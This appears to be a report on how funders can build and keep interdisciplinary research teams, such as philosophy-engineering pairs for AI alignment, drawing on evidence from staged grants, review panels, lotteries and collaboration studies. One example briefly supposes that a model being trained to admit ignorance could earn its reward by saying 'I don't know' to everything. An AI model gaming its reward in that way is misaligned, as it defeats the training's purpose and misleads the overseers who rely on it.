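Staged funding produces more good projects than full grants at the start only if the funder can judge well enough which teams should get more money. Suppose a funder has £3 million and one in four new teams would do good work with £300,000. If it gives ten teams £300,000 each straight away, it can expect 2.5 good projects. For the same total, it could give 24 teams £50,000 each and then give six of them another £300,000. About six of the 24 teams would be good. A perfect panel would pick all six, but a panel that did no better than chance would pick 1.5 on average, fewer than with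 no staging. To break even, about 42% of the teams the panel picks have to be good, compared with 25% of the original 24.

This leaves out the benefits of the first stage, such as teams that don't get the large grant but carry on with other money. It also assumes that teams are good or bad from the start, when a year of work together may improve them. Both points favour staging. Still, a funder that doubts its panel can do much better than chance should spend less on the first stage or let more teams through.

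The proportion of teams that continue to the next stage also affects how they behave. A team has good reason to keep its ideas to itself if only three of 24 will continue, but it loses little by sharing a data set with another team if half will. The funder should publish a range in advance, such as "between six and ten of the 24 teams", so that people can decide whether the odds justify the effort.

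### Size, length and the gap between stages

The first award has to buy people's time. If an experienced researcher costs £90,000 a year, one day a week for a philosopher and an engineer comes to £36,000 over a year. A £50,000 grant leaves £14,000 for travel, computing and paying people to take part in a small experiment. U-LINK's first award similarly gave each team $40,000 explicitly for protected time, which most professors used as summer salary. At MCubed, by contrast, half the money had to support graduate students and postdocs, according to the consultancy EAB (2019). That suits laboratories, where students can run the experiments, but is less useful to philosophers, who need time to think about the problem themselves.

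Paying for existing staff also prevents most of the problems caused by funding gaps between stages. Sinergia's reviewers took six months to reach decisions. If a team applies for its second grant when a one-year first grant runs out and waits that long, a postdoc on the project goes unpaid for half a year and will probably leave. A professor who spent one day a week on the project goes back to other work in the meantime. U-LINK waited until the second stage to give each team a full-time doctoral assistant.

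Some teams will include people without permanent jobs, and a rule against hiring would shut them out. For these teams, the first grant could last 15 months, with a short report due in month 10 and a decision by month 12. Successful teams then continue without a break, and the others have three months to finish or look elsewhere. For a researcher who costs £60,000 a year, the three extra months cost £15,000. If eight of the 24 teams need this, the total is £120,000, or 4% of the £3 million budget.

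### What to ask of a new team after a year

A team that already knows what it wants to build can have a prototype in nine months, but a philosopher and an engineer may need a year to agree on a question. Demanding results in the first stage would therefore favour people who arrived with a finished project. Publications are a particularly poor test this early. Only 25% of North Carolina's pilot grants had led to a paper by 2018, when some of the grants were nine years old. The first stage also should not require applications to other funders, as Davis and colleagues recommend for university seed programmes. U-LINK asked for those only in the second year of the larger grant.

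A funder can reasonably ask for a question that neither partner could have written alone, with some evidence that the team can study it. For example, a philosopher and an engineer might study what an AI assistant should do when a user asks for something the user will later regret. The philosopher might separate what people ask for, what they want, and what they would want after thinking it over. The engineer needs categories that a person can apply to thousands of real requests. After a year, the team could submit a two-page statement of the question, 50 requests for which the three categories give different answers, and a small test of whether ordinary people can tell the categories apart.

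If the test fails because people can't apply the categories consistently, the team has learned that an AI system couldn't be trained on their judgements either. The team should then be able to propose a different question for the second stage, so the funder should not copy SBIR's rule against changing strategy. The panel should care about what the partners learned from the failure and whether both changed their minds about anything.

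Some teams will find that they have no common question. They should be able to say so in a page, without repaying what they have spent, and apply again with other partners. Otherwise they have a strong incentive to pretend to agree, and the funder will find out only after it has paid for the second stage.

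## Judging proposals that no single expert can judge

Staged funding depends on a panel that can tell which teams deserve the larger award. A panel of engineers can check whether a team could train its model but may miss a flaw in the philosopher's argument, and a panel of philosophers has the opposite problem. Researchers who work across disciplines have long complained that they lose grants because of this. The best evidence that they do lose out comes from Australia.

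### 18,476 Australian proposals

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed every proposal, funded or rejected, that the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme received from 2010 to 2014. The programme covers nearly every subject except most medical research. Applicants choose from 1,238 field codes and state what percentage of the project belongs to each one they choose. The codes form a tree in which phylogenetics, for example, is part of evolutionary biology, which is part of the biological sciences.

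Bromham and colleagues borrowed a measure that ecologists use to compare the mix of species in different places. It treats research fields like species, which are close relatives if they share most of their branch of the tree. If a proposal uses $n$ codes (two or more), $p_i$ is the share of code $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two codes, its interdisciplinary distance is

$$\mathrm{IDD} = \frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}\,p_i p_j$$

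This is the Rao-Stirling measure, rescaled so that the maximum is 1 however many fields there are. A proposal with one code scores 0. A proposal split evenly between two fields at opposite ends of the tree scores 1, and a 90/10 split between the same two fields scores 0.36. An even split between two close fields, a distance of 0.2 apart, scores 0.2.

Proposals that combine a wider spread of fields are less likely to be funded. The fitted success rate falls from about 20.5% at a spread score of 0 to 14.7% at a score of 1. At those rates, an applicant whose proposals always scored 1 would have to apply about 40% more often than one whose proposals always scored 0 to win the same number of grants.

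The gap in success rates between interdisciplinary and narrower proposals remained after Bromham and colleagues allowed for the year, the number of field codes, the main research field, the number of lead investigators and the type of university. Nearly every field did worse when it mixed with others. If joint projects simply had the average success rate of their fields, mixing would have helped the fields that usually win fewer grants. Larger teams did slightly better than small ones, and team size was almost unrelated to the spread of fields, so reviewers don't seem to have been marking down collaboration itself.

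### Unsuited reviewers or weaker proposals

The two obvious explanations are that reviewers can't appreciate the whole project, and that the proposals are worse because a team needs time to develop a common language and has to explain two subjects in the space that others use for one. The Australian figures can't distinguish between these explanations because they include no independent measure of quality.

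Bammer's *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* gives an example of what reviewers can miss. Bammer worked on whether Australia should prescribe heroin to dependent users. The police worried that a clinic would attract users from elsewhere, a question that belonged to none of the disciplines involved. The project also needed demographers to estimate the number of users and philosophers to assess the ethics, but only the economists did anything ground-breaking in their own field. A philosopher reviewing the ethics might have found it pedestrian, although the project needed it. Alignment proposals have the same problem. An experiment on deceptive AI may need the familiar distinction between lying and misleading, which a reviewer for a philosophy journal would reject as unoriginal.

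One way to tell the two explanations apart is to look at how the funded teams perform. Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2019), in *Evaluation in Research Funding Agencies*, did this for EPSRC applications from the engineering departments of 40 British universities between 1991 and 2007. They distinguish penalising a characteristic from being biased against it. A funder that rejects diverse teams because they produce worse research is penalising diversity, which is reasonable. It is biased only if diverse teams are less likely to get funding but more likely to succeed when they do.

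By this definition, EPSRC was biased. Banal-Estañol and colleagues found that teams whose members differed more in knowledge, education or scientific ability were significantly less likely to get funding, but generally more likely to produce successful research, as measured by publications. A prestigious leader reduced the disadvantage at the application stage but made no significant difference to how much diversity helped the research. This suggests that reviewers saw a prestigious leader as protection against a risk that diverse teams did not pose.

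The test can only measure the results of funded projects, and a diverse team that got past sceptical reviewers may be unusually good. Banal-Estañol and colleagues adjust for this statistically, but they also have to assume that diverse teams start with projects as promising as those of other teams of the same ability and seniority. Their teams were also made up of engineers, who have far more in common with each other than an engineer has with a philosopher.

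Interdisciplinary research looks better when judged by careers than by single proposals. Among 709 pairs of British researchers with similar records from 2006 to 2010, those funded by several research councils won more and larger grants from 2011 to 2018 than those funded by only one. In a related comparison of 958 pairs, the researchers with several funders published about as many papers but attracted fewer citations. The grant figures leave out rejected proposals. Researchers already known to several councils have more places to apply, so they may have applied more often and had a lower success rate, which would fit the Australian result.

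### How UKRI's panels worked

UKRI designed its £65 million cross-council scheme on the theory that reviewers were the obstacle to funding interdisciplinary research. It recruited an Interdisciplinary Assessment College of about 300 people from more than 1,300 applicants, and used it in place of written reviews by specialists. UKRI trained assessors before each stage to distinguish interdisciplinary projects from multidisciplinary ones, and gave chairs extra training in handling disagreement. It paid members for panel meetings and let them apply for grants themselves, subject to its usual conflict-of-interest rules.

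Davé and colleagues describe how it worked. UKRI divided research into five broad areas and set up a panel for each of the ten possible pairs. A philosopher and an engineer would go to the panel for arts and humanities with engineering and physical sciences. Each full proposal then went through the following steps:

1. Three assessors read the proposal and discuss it on an online board.
2. They agree on a single set of comments and questions, and the applicants reply.
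3. Each assessor reads the reply and submits a score out of 10.
4. At the panel meeting, the three present their views and scores in turn, and the chair looks for a score they can all accept.
5. The panel sorts its proposals into five bands, from A* down to D.
6. Observers who have each sat in on at least three panels report any differences in how the panels behaved, and UKRI makes the final decision.

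The second step is the cleverest because the assessors must settle contradictions between their reviews before the applicants reply. Under the usual system, applicants may have to answer one review asking for more theory and another asking for less. Several applicants used the reply to explain things they had left out of the proposal.

The outline stage was cruder in the first round, when three assessors scored each outline alone without ever meeting, and groups of three chairs settled the cases where scores diverged. About half of the 899 eligible outlines fell into the bottom band. Many of them applied a tool such as AI to another subject without contributing anything to the field the tool came from. In the second round, UKRI dropped 148 outlines with consistently low scores, and panels discussed the rest.

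### The lottery in practice

UKRI used partial randomisation, the lottery among fundable proposals, only when it couldn't fund every proposal that the panels had put in the same band. It funded the A* proposals outright and limited how many each panel could nominate, so that a generous panel couldn't take most of the money. In the first round, 27 proposals were in band A and the budget covered 18 of them, so UKRI drew lots. In the second round, it could afford everything in bands A* and A, so there was no draw.

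Most people the evaluators interviewed accepted the idea of drawing lots, though some applicants felt it was unfair and a few found it off-putting. In the first round, nearly half of the panel chairs who answered a survey were satisfied with it, while 23% were neutral and 23% dissatisfied. In the second round, 70% thought it added value, even though nobody had drawn lots.

Two details are worth changing. UKRI put proposals from all the panels into one draw, so a small panel could have lost all its band A proposals by chance. One interviewee suggested drawing separately within panels. Applicants whose proposals were among the nine that lost the draw could reapply in the second round, but they had to repeat their university's selection and both stages. Since the panels had judged these proposals as good as the 18 winners, a funder could put them straight into the next draw.

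### Did the panels choose better?

The widest combinations did not do worst, contrary to what Bromham's results would suggest. The table adds up both rounds, using Davé and colleagues' counts for each panel.

| Panel | Outlines | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two areas of science, engineering or medicine | 667 | 31 | 4.6% |
| One of those with social science or the humanities | 664 | 34 | 5.1% |
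| Social science with arts and humanities | 103 | 3 | 2.9% |
| All panels | 1,434 | 68 | 4.7% |

(Elsewhere the evaluation gives 21 awards in the first row and one in the third, but the panel counts add up to 31 and three.)

UKRI partly produced this result by promoting outlines from band B to the next stage. It promoted 44 in the first round, 33 of them to even out success rates between panels, and did the same with 12 in the second round. Success rates within the middle row also differ in a way that matters for alignment. Engineering and physical sciences with social science won 11 awards from 187 outlines, or 5.9%. Engineering and physical sciences with arts and humanities, where most philosophers would apply, won three from 108, or 2.8%. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but first-round scores for interdisciplinarity also varied especially widely on the arts and humanities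 panel, which may mean that its assessors interpreted the term in different ways.

The winners drew on a slightly wider mix of fields than the applicants as a whole. On the Herfindahl index, where lower means more diverse, first-round awards averaged 0.309 and applications 0.343. This is unsurprising, because breadth was one of the things the panels were looking for, whereas in Australia it had counted against a proposal.

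The evaluators also measured novelty, using a model trained on the text of papers that led to Nobel prizes, which compares a proposal with the most similar earlier work. The odds of landing in the more novel group were about 1.5 times higher for the scheme's first-round applications than for similar projects from other UKRI programmes, and about 2.3 times higher in the second round. The difference in average novelty in the second round narrowly missed statistical significance. The comparison is mostly with one other scheme, because 1,018 of the 1,094 projects in the comparison group came from a single programme on global challenges. The novelty scores are also based on project summaries, and the scheme's applicants wrote theirs for a call that asked for breakthroughs.

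The evaluators also scored how strongly each proposal's text signalled interdisciplinary work, by comparing its sentences with examples that two people had rated. Funded proposals scored higher than unfunded ones. But within band A, lottery winners also scored higher than losers, which shows that a gap between groups of 18 and nine can appear by chance. Scores also jumped in the second round, largely because UKRI had told applicants what to write about.

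Much of the evidence that the process worked is opinion. Davé and colleagues conclude that panel discussion is fairer and more robust than moderation by chairs, partly on the basis of assessors' opinions. When UKRI asked 28 chairs and observers whether meetings of the whole panel were better at identifying strong proposals, about 13 agreed and most of the others were neutral. The evaluators interviewed 16 successful applicants and six unsuccessful ones. Davé and colleagues report that only 45% of the first-round applicants who answered a survey expected, before they knew their results, that interdisciplinary work would get a fair assessment, and 28% didn't know.

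A more objective argument is that scores spread out after discussion, which the evaluators take as a sign that panels could tell proposals apart more clearly. Some of the extra spread comes from the method of comparison, because they compared the agreed scores with the average of three individual scores, and averages tend to vary less than individual scores.

One finding supports the view that some mixed proposals are weaker. In the second round, panels rated 96 outlines a clear fit to the scheme but rejected 38, and in 37 of those cases they doubted whether the approach would achieve the project's aims. These assessors had chosen to judge interdisciplinary work and had training in it, so it's hard to attribute all the rejections to prejudice. However, an assessor who doesn't know a method may also doubt that it will work.

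Nobody yet knows whether the panels picked good projects, because the second round's awards were only announced in January 2026 and the last projects may run until 2028. Even then, there will be no way to tell which projects ordinary reviewers would have picked. A funder could test this cheaply by sending 30 proposals through both panels and ordinary review and acting on only one set of decisions, as in Stafford's shadow experiments.

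### What low odds cost the applicants

In the first round, 36 of 979 outlines led to awards. In the second round, UKRI capped the number of outlines from each university, and universities submitted 576 of their 1,060 internal bids. These led to 98 full proposals and 32 awards. The success rate for outlines rose from 3.7% to 5.6%, but 3.0% of the internal bids led to awards.

The cost to applicants depends on how long the forms take. If an outline takes $a$ days of a team's time and a full proposal takes $b$, the time spent for each award is

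$$\frac{a}{s_1 s_2} + \frac{b}{s_2}$$

where $s_1$ is the share of outlines that go on to a full proposal and $s_2$ is the share of full proposals that win. Suppose that an outline takes five days and a full proposal 25. These are guesses, and a team of six could easily spend more. In the first round, 17% of outlines became full proposals and 21% of those won, so applicants spent about 254 days per award, more than a person's working year. At £90,000 a year for an experienced researcher, that is about £100,000, or roughly a tenth of the average award if UKRI spent its whole budget.

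Without the outline stage, 979 full proposals would have taken about 680 days per award, so shortlisting saved a lot of time. If an internal bid takes as long as an outline, the second round still took about 242 days per award. The universities' selection therefore saved very little time, but it spared UKRI's assessors several hundred outlines. Some assessors thought the second round's proposals were safer and less innovative, and wondered whether universities had put forward the ones they thought most likely to win.

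A process like this makes no sense for small grants. If each grant were £50,000, applicants would together spend time worth about twice that on applying. With a two-page form that takes two days and a one-in-four chance of success, they would spend eight days per award, worth about £3,300. The Swiss evidence suggests that planning a project together has some value even for teams that aren't funded, but teams have little reason to plan seriously for an outline when fewer than one in 20 will be funded.

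### Who should sit on an alignment panel

Perhaps a few dozen people could judge both a philosophical argument and a training method to a professional standard, and many of them will want to apply for the money. A panel needs fewer of them if it doesn't ask every member to judge everything.

If three assessors read each of a fund's 40 proposals, a panel of 12 would have ten proposals each. The panel could have four machine-learning researchers, four philosophers or social scientists, and four people who have published in both areas, with one from each group reading every proposal. In UKRI's scheme, assessors whose experience covered both the sciences and the humanities or social sciences gave lower scores in both rounds, so if only some proposals had such an assessor, those proposals would be at a disadvantage.

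The funder could reduce conflicts of interest by recruiting some assessors abroad and letting people judge one round and apply in the next. Training can be short. About two thirds of UKRI's first assessors said that more practical examples would increase their confidence, so half a day spent scoring two old proposals and arguing about the results is probably better than a lecture on interdisciplinarity.

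Funders also need to ask each assessor a different question. For example, a project might train a model to admit when it doesn't know something, using a philosopher's account of when a person is entitled to make a claim.

- The philosopher judges whether the account holds up and suits this problem. It doesn't have to be new to philosophy.
- The engineer judges whether the team can run the training, and whether the model could earn its reward by saying "I don't know" to everything.
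- The third assessor judges whether the two halves need each other. If the team could replace the philosopher's account with a rule that the model must be 80% confident, and the experiment would be the same, they don't.

The first two answers work better as a pass or fail than as a score. Reviewers should reject a proposal for an unsound argument or an impossible experiment, but not because a philosopher finds the philosophy dull or an engineer has seen the training method before. UKRI's panels found the last question hardest. They were most inclined to give applicants the benefit of the doubt on whether each discipline would gain from the project, and in the first round they may have taken a varied team as a sign that the project was well integrated.

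### When one discipline decides everything

A panel with the right mix of expertise can still defer to some of its members. Evaluators who observed UKRI's panels noticed that scientists and engineers seemed confident judging the humanities and social science in a proposal. They suspected that humanities and social science researchers were less confident judging the science and engineering, but had no direct evidence of this. The evaluators disagreed about whether the panelist who knew the topic best tended to dominate.

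Counting who talks most is a poor test of who influences a panel. In UKRI's panels, how often people spoke depended mostly on how far apart the scores were. Comparing each assessor's score from before the meeting with the final score is a better test. The earlier scores would also show where assessors disagreed, for instance if an engineer and a philosopher differed on four of five proposals.

| Proposal | Engineer | Philosopher | Final score |
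|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The final score differs from the engineer's by 0.2 points on average and from the philosopher's by 2.2. Every proposal may have had a technical flaw that only the engineer saw, so the chair should ask what changed the philosopher's mind. A good answer names a specific flaw, such as "It can't be trained on that data", rather than "I assumed the engineers knew best". The chair can ask after the first five or six proposals, while there is still time to go back to them.

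The written reasons for rejection are also worth checking. If proposals were rejected only for their baselines or computing budgets, and never for their arguments, the philosophers either had no influence or had nothing to object to.

Someone other than the chair should watch for one discipline dominating the discussion. EPSRC has piloted Process Panel Advisors, specially trained academics who help panels reduce bias in their discussions. These advisors, or UKRI's observers, would also be suited to protecting one discipline from another, although EPSRC didn't create the role for that. Changing who speaks first also helps. UKRI's lead assessor opened with a summary and a score, which the others then had to agree with or challenge, so the philosopher should open on half the proposals.

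If the scores still follow the engineers' views, the funder could let the philosophers and the engineers each add to the lottery one proposal that the rest of the panel had ranked too low to qualify, provided it passed both tests of soundness.

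## Keeping teams together after the first grant

A panel can pick an excellent team without knowing whether its members will want to keep working together after the grant ends. Most scientific collaborations are short. The Scientist reports that Alexander Petersen, of the IMT Institute for Advanced Studies Lucca in Italy, traced the co-authors of 473 biologists and physicists through their careers. Between 60% and 80% of a given scientist's collaborations lasted a year or less, measured from the first joint paper to the last, and about 1% lasted two decades or more. The scientists had 166,000 collaborators, or about 350 each, so many of the short collaborations must have been single papers with long author lists. Even so, it would not be unusual for an interdisciplinary team to separate after one paper.

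### Which collaborations lasted at Stanford

Dahlander and McFarland (2013), in *Ties That Last*, asked whether the things that bring two academics together also keep them together. They used records of joint publications, grant applications (including failed ones) and dissertation committees for the 3,052 people who were on Stanford's faculty at some point between 1993 and 2007. They paired each newly hired, untenured professor fresh from a doctorate with every colleague, which gave just over five million possible partnerships. For each year, they estimated the odds that a pair would publish together for the first time or, if they had already done so, that they would publish together again. In an average year, about 23% of pairs who had already published together did so again.

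The table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds, in the version of the analysis that allows for lasting differences between individuals.

| Factor | First joint paper | Another joint paper |
|---|---|---|
| Same department | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Same research centre | 2.5 | No clear effect |
| A collaborator in common | 2.8 | No clear effect |
| Highest degree in the same subject | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Each other kind of joint work | Doesn't apply | 2.5 |
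| Two joint papers in a year instead of one | Doesn't apply | 3.1 |

Applying for a grant together or sitting on the same student's dissertation committee mattered a good deal for whether a pair of researchers kept working together. The things that had helped them find each other mattered much less, and the number of citations their joint papers received made no detectable difference.

Some of this is encouraging for mixed teams. Academics rarely start working with someone in another department, but once they have, being in different departments discourages them much less from continuing. Partners with degrees in the same subject were actually less likely to continue than those with degrees in different subjects, although that result appeared in only one version of the analysis and not for grant applications. Dahlander and McFarland are more pessimistic. They write that interdisciplinary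 collaborations often fall apart, and that they need several kinds of joint work and some success to continue. Their figures support the need for several kinds of joint work, but not the need for success.

The Stanford test is also much easier to pass than a test of whether a team is still together three to five years after its grant. A pair could pass the Stanford test by publishing a second paper from the same project. Two people who get on well will take on more joint work and stay together longer, so giving an unhappy team a shared student may do nothing to keep it together.

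### Research centres

A research centre is a bigger commitment than a grant to one team. It brings together people from several departments to work on a common subject and pays for shared resources such as statisticians, training and meetings. *Assessing the Value of Team Science* (Hall, Stokols and colleagues, 2012) compared centres with ordinary grants in tobacco research. The US National Cancer Institute launched its tobacco centres in 1999 and expected their members to develop theories and methods that went beyond any one discipline. Each centre had to run at least three projects, each about the size of a standard NIH research grant.

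Hall and colleagues studied the six centres that were funded continuously from 1999 to 2009, which ran 39 projects. They matched these projects with two sets of ordinary tobacco grants. The grants in one set lasted ten years, and those in the other mostly lasted five, like most of the centres' projects.

| | Centres | Ten-year grants | Mostly five-year grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 21 | 39 |
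| Papers in year 2 | 6 | 28 | 9 |
| Papers in year 3 | 31 | 21 | 15 |
| Papers over ten years | 579 | 359 | 251 |
| Papers per project per year | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.01 |
| Projects with no papers | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Average co-authors per paper | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

The centres started slowly, and a funder that judged all three groups on their papers in year two would have ranked them last. Hall and colleagues suggest that the centres first had to set up their administration and agree on goals and vocabulary. They had also hired more junior investigators. By year five the centres had published more papers in total than the ten-year grants, and after ten years they had published 61% more.

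However, the centres' individual projects published at almost the same rate as the ten-year grants. The two groups also covered similar amounts of project time, 225 project-years against 210. The centres' lead therefore came almost entirely from shared facilities, small pilot projects and work between centres, which Hall and colleagues left out of the project-level comparison. All of that cost extra money, and they didn't compare papers per dollar. (In the centres' favour, two very productive grants held by the same scientist raise the ten-year average. Without them it drops from 1.70 to 1.09.)

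Only one of the centres' 39 projects published nothing, compared with ten of the 39 shorter grants. But Hall and colleagues included only centres that had kept their funding for the whole decade, and most of Hall's team worked for the institute that funded the centres. The study's figures also mostly cover papers written during the funding, so they can't show whether the tobacco researchers kept working together afterwards.

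*Superstars in the making?* (Biancani, Dahlander and colleagues, 2018) studied interdisciplinary centres at Stanford from 1993 to 2014. It compared each professor's ties to centres in one year with their publications, grants, inventions, students, media mentions, awards and funding the next. The centres attracted professors who were already productive, and membership then raised their activity further, by more than departments or joint appointments did. A university that simply compared members with non-members would therefore overestimate the effect of its centres.

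A centre may make its members busier without keeping particular pairs together. In the earlier Stanford study, sharing a centre helped people start working together but had no clear effect on whether they continued. The estimate for continuing is imprecise because only about 3% of existing partnerships shared a centre. It is compatible with anything from a 60% cut in the odds of another paper to a 70% rise.

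Centres also vary a lot in how their members work together. Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland compared three centres. At an environmental centre, people combined knowledge from several fields to frame problems in new ways. At a centre on premature birth, leaders organised the collaboration from the top.

### What it costs the individual

People leave mixed teams partly because staying can hurt their careers. In *Prominent but Less Productive*, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015) studied 854 scientists at American research centres and their roughly 32,000 papers. They scored the mix of fields in each paper's references with a version of Rao-Stirling diversity, which accounts for the distance between fields. A scientist whose work was more interdisciplinary than 80% of the sample had published fewer papers than one at the 20% mark (24 versus 26) but received more citations (297 versus 253).

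That looks like a good exchange, but the citation figure leaves out the citations that the missing papers would have earned. When Leahey and colleagues included those, the overall effect on citations was slightly negative. Interdisciplinary work was also riskier, with more papers that did very well and more that hardly anyone cited. (The pivot penalty is a separate matter, since a scientist can cite a wide mix of fields for 20 years without changing subject.)

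Leahey (2018), in *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research*, reports from the same research that a rise of 0.10 on the 0-to-1 interdisciplinarity scale was associated with 9.6% fewer papers over a career and 6.2% more citations. At that rate, a difference of two papers in 26 puts the two scientists less than 0.1 apart. A philosopher who joins a machine-learning project will probably move much further along the scale, and the sample contained no philosophers, so the loss of papers for one is unknown.

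Leahey and colleagues found little sign that journal review was slowing interdisciplinary work. Among 711 articles in two journals, time under review was unrelated to how interdisciplinary a paper was. The delay seems to come earlier, while collaborators learn each other's subjects and try to agree. Citing more fields didn't reduce output unless the fields were far apart. People who kept the same collaborators lost less output, which is a good reason for a funder to help teams stay together.

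Scientists who wrote separate papers in different fields published more than others. A psychologist and an engineer who each write their own paper are therefore making a sensible career choice, even if the funder wanted one that combined their ideas. That may help explain why so many of the NSF's cybersecurity teams divided their work.

The evidence on philosophers comes from Leahey and a colleague, who interviewed 18 tenured scholars in English, history and philosophy. All had won a Mellon Foundation fellowship, which paid for a year's training in another discipline. About 44% said the change had reduced their output. One philosopher, who had taught himself a branch of mathematics, said of the gap in his publications, "It looks like I went into a coma or something." 61% complained of a lack of support, mostly from colleagues and administrators, while only 17% mentioned a lack of research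 money.

### Why it is worse before tenure

Everyone in those interviews already had a permanent job. The penalty doesn't seem to be bigger for young scientists. Leahey and colleagues found it in the first five years of a career and, if anything, it was slightly stronger among older scientists. But a two-year gap in publications can matter more to a lecturer, who may be up for promotion during it, than to a professor, who still gets paid.

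Hiring committees make this worse because they usually compare people within one discipline. Suppose two philosophers apply for the same permanent post. One has published four articles in philosophy journals. The other has published two, along with a conference paper on AI deception that has six authors. The committee may not know the conference and can't tell what the philosopher contributed to the paper. The paper might eventually be cited hundreds of times, but a philosopher on a three-year contract can't wait for that. In many social sciences, too, a prominent place on the author list counts for more than being one of many authors.

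Journals matter here mainly because of how departments rank them. According to the National Academies' 2025 report on team science, a department that rewards only publications in its own discipline's journals discourages people from collaborating outside it. Staying within one's own discipline may also bring considerable rewards, at least in medicine, as de Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner (2022) conclude in *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*.

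The National Academies recommend that departments give credit for different authorship roles and for papers in interdisciplinary journals. They cite the University of Southern California's promotion policy, which explains how outside letters and the candidate's own statement can show what the candidate contributed to a team. A funder can't make a philosophy department adopt these sensible changes, but it can ask the department to say in writing, before the grant starts, how it will count joint papers. If the department refuses, the junior researcher will at least know beforehand that joint papers may count for little.

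### What a funder can pay for

The National Academies' committee found limited evidence on how to support science teams, and much of its advice comes from research on teams in general, such as those in companies. Later the same year, Gill (2025) noted in *Bridging Recommendations from the NASEM Team Science Report and CRA/CCC Best Practices* that the Computing Community Consortium's guidance for funders echoed the report. This shows that computer scientists agree with the advice, but it isn't new evidence that the advice works.

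Longer grants have the best evidence behind them, though it isn't strong. In the tobacco study, ten-year grants produced 1.70 papers a year, while grants that mostly lasted five years produced 1.01. But ten-year grants are usually five-year grants that reviewers have renewed, and reviewers tend to renew productive projects, as Hall and colleagues point out. A funder can make a grant last longer without spending more, since one day a week for four years costs the same as two days a week for two. The longer grant gives a philosopher and an engineer twice as long to get used to each other. It suits people with permanent jobs, but not postdocs, who can't live on one day's pay a week.

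*Bridging money*, which keeps a team going between grants, doesn't seem to have been tested, but it's cheap. Six months of a postdoc's time costs about £30,000, and one day a week for two senior partners over the same period costs another £18,000. The funder could restrict it to teams that have already applied for their next grant, which would rule out those that have nothing more to do together. If more teams qualify than it can afford to help, it can choose among them by lot and compare those it funds with those it doesn't to find out whether bridging money makes any difference.

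Shared posts have some indirect support. At Stanford, pairs who had other kinds of joint work were more likely to continue, and a PhD student with one supervisor in philosophy and one in computer science gives both supervisors a reason to meet for several years. But Stanford professors published less after taking joint appointments in two departments, according to a study by Biancani and others cited by Leahey and colleagues. A professor with two departments can easily end up with two sets of meetings and two sets of colleagues to please. The National Academies suggest a written agreement on how much teaching and administration each department can ask for.

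A shared student or postdoc also takes on the career risk that the senior partners have avoided. Each one needs a home discipline, at least one paper that counts in that discipline, and a supervisor there who is willing to write references.

Coordination staff arrange meetings, keep track of who is doing what and help with the next application. The National Academies describe most of the research on these jobs as theoretical, anecdotal or based on single cases. Stephens and colleagues came closest to testing whether such support helps. They looked back at applications from an American medical school and found that teams coached in teamwork were more likely to win funding, with a noticeable gain for new teams. Teams that ask for coaching may be better organised to begin with, so this is weak evidence too.

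A team of three has little need for its own coordinator. One coordinator costing £60,000 a year could support 12 small teams for £5,000 each. The funder should employ the coordinator directly. Project grants usually pay for these posts, so the contract tends to end just when the team needs help with its next application.

Paying for a new journal looks like a poor use of money. A friendlier journal won't help if peer review isn't what holds interdisciplinary papers up, and a philosophy department may give no credit for a journal it has never heard of. New journals can also help a separate field develop alongside the one the funder wanted to change, as happened with research on the ethics of the human genome. Funders would probably help more by paying for a special issue of an established philosophy or psychology journal, or for three extra months for the philosopher to turn the team's work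 into an article for philosophers. Nobody has tested either option, but both would give the junior partner a publication that a hiring committee can recognise.

### Funding schemes close too

Good results don't guarantee that a programme survives, so a successful team may find that the scheme that funded it has closed. Tufts University retired its seed programme in 2020 despite reporting returns from it. Switzerland merged Sinergia into its general project funding, although the evidence for Sinergia is better than for almost any other programme of its kind. UKRI won't continue its cross-council pilot in the same form. Universities are reluctant to create permanent posts around a scheme that may last only two rounds.

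Closing a scheme also makes it less likely that anybody will find out whether it worked. The UK pilot's last projects may run until 2028, so checking which teams were still together three to five years later would mean waiting until 2031 to 2033. By then the staff who ran the scheme will probably have moved on. When a scheme starts, its funder can set aside money for the follow-up and choose a university to do it. Checking the publications of 60 teams and sending each member a short questionnaire would take a few weeks, as long as somebody still has the list of members and permission to use it.

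When a funder moves interdisciplinary teams into its general competition, as Switzerland did, they have to compete with single-discipline proposals again. That may be fair if the general panels have learned how to judge interdisciplinary work, but otherwise the teams face the same disadvantage as before. A funder that knows its scheme is temporary should state in the call when it will end, so that researchers don't plan their careers around funding that won't be available.

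### Before agreeing to change subject

Changing subject is hardest for postdocs and lecturers who have started to build a record in one discipline but don't yet have a permanent job in it. When a project needs someone to change direction completely, a funder should ask tenured professors first and these researchers last.

A junior researcher who gets such an offer should find out how long the salary lasts, what work their department will give credit for, and whether the engineers would want to keep working together afterwards. Two years of funding is not much use if learning the subject takes one year and getting a paper through review takes another. Keeping up their old subject part-time also gives them something to fall back on if the scheme closes or the partner loses interest.

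The safest projects are those that would be worth doing even without the grant. For example, a psychologist who studies how jurors judge expert witnesses could test whether people can spot a dishonest AI debater, and write up the results for both a machine-learning conference and a psychology journal. If the team broke up after two years, the psychologist would still have an article about how people decide whom to believe. If they had spent those years learning to train the AI debaters instead, they might be a competent junior engineer with no new research to show a psychology department.

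## A worked programme for alignment research

AISI's Alignment Project is the largest fund that has tried to draw many disciplines into alignment research, though it used hardly any of the methods other funders use to build mixed teams. It is still the best starting point for planning a new programme, because its results give some idea of who wins when a call is open to everyone and the grants are generous.

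### What the Alignment Project did

AISI opened the fund on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and announced 60 awards in February 2026, roughly one for every 13 applications. By then OpenAI, Microsoft and other new backers had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 a project if the 60 share all of it.

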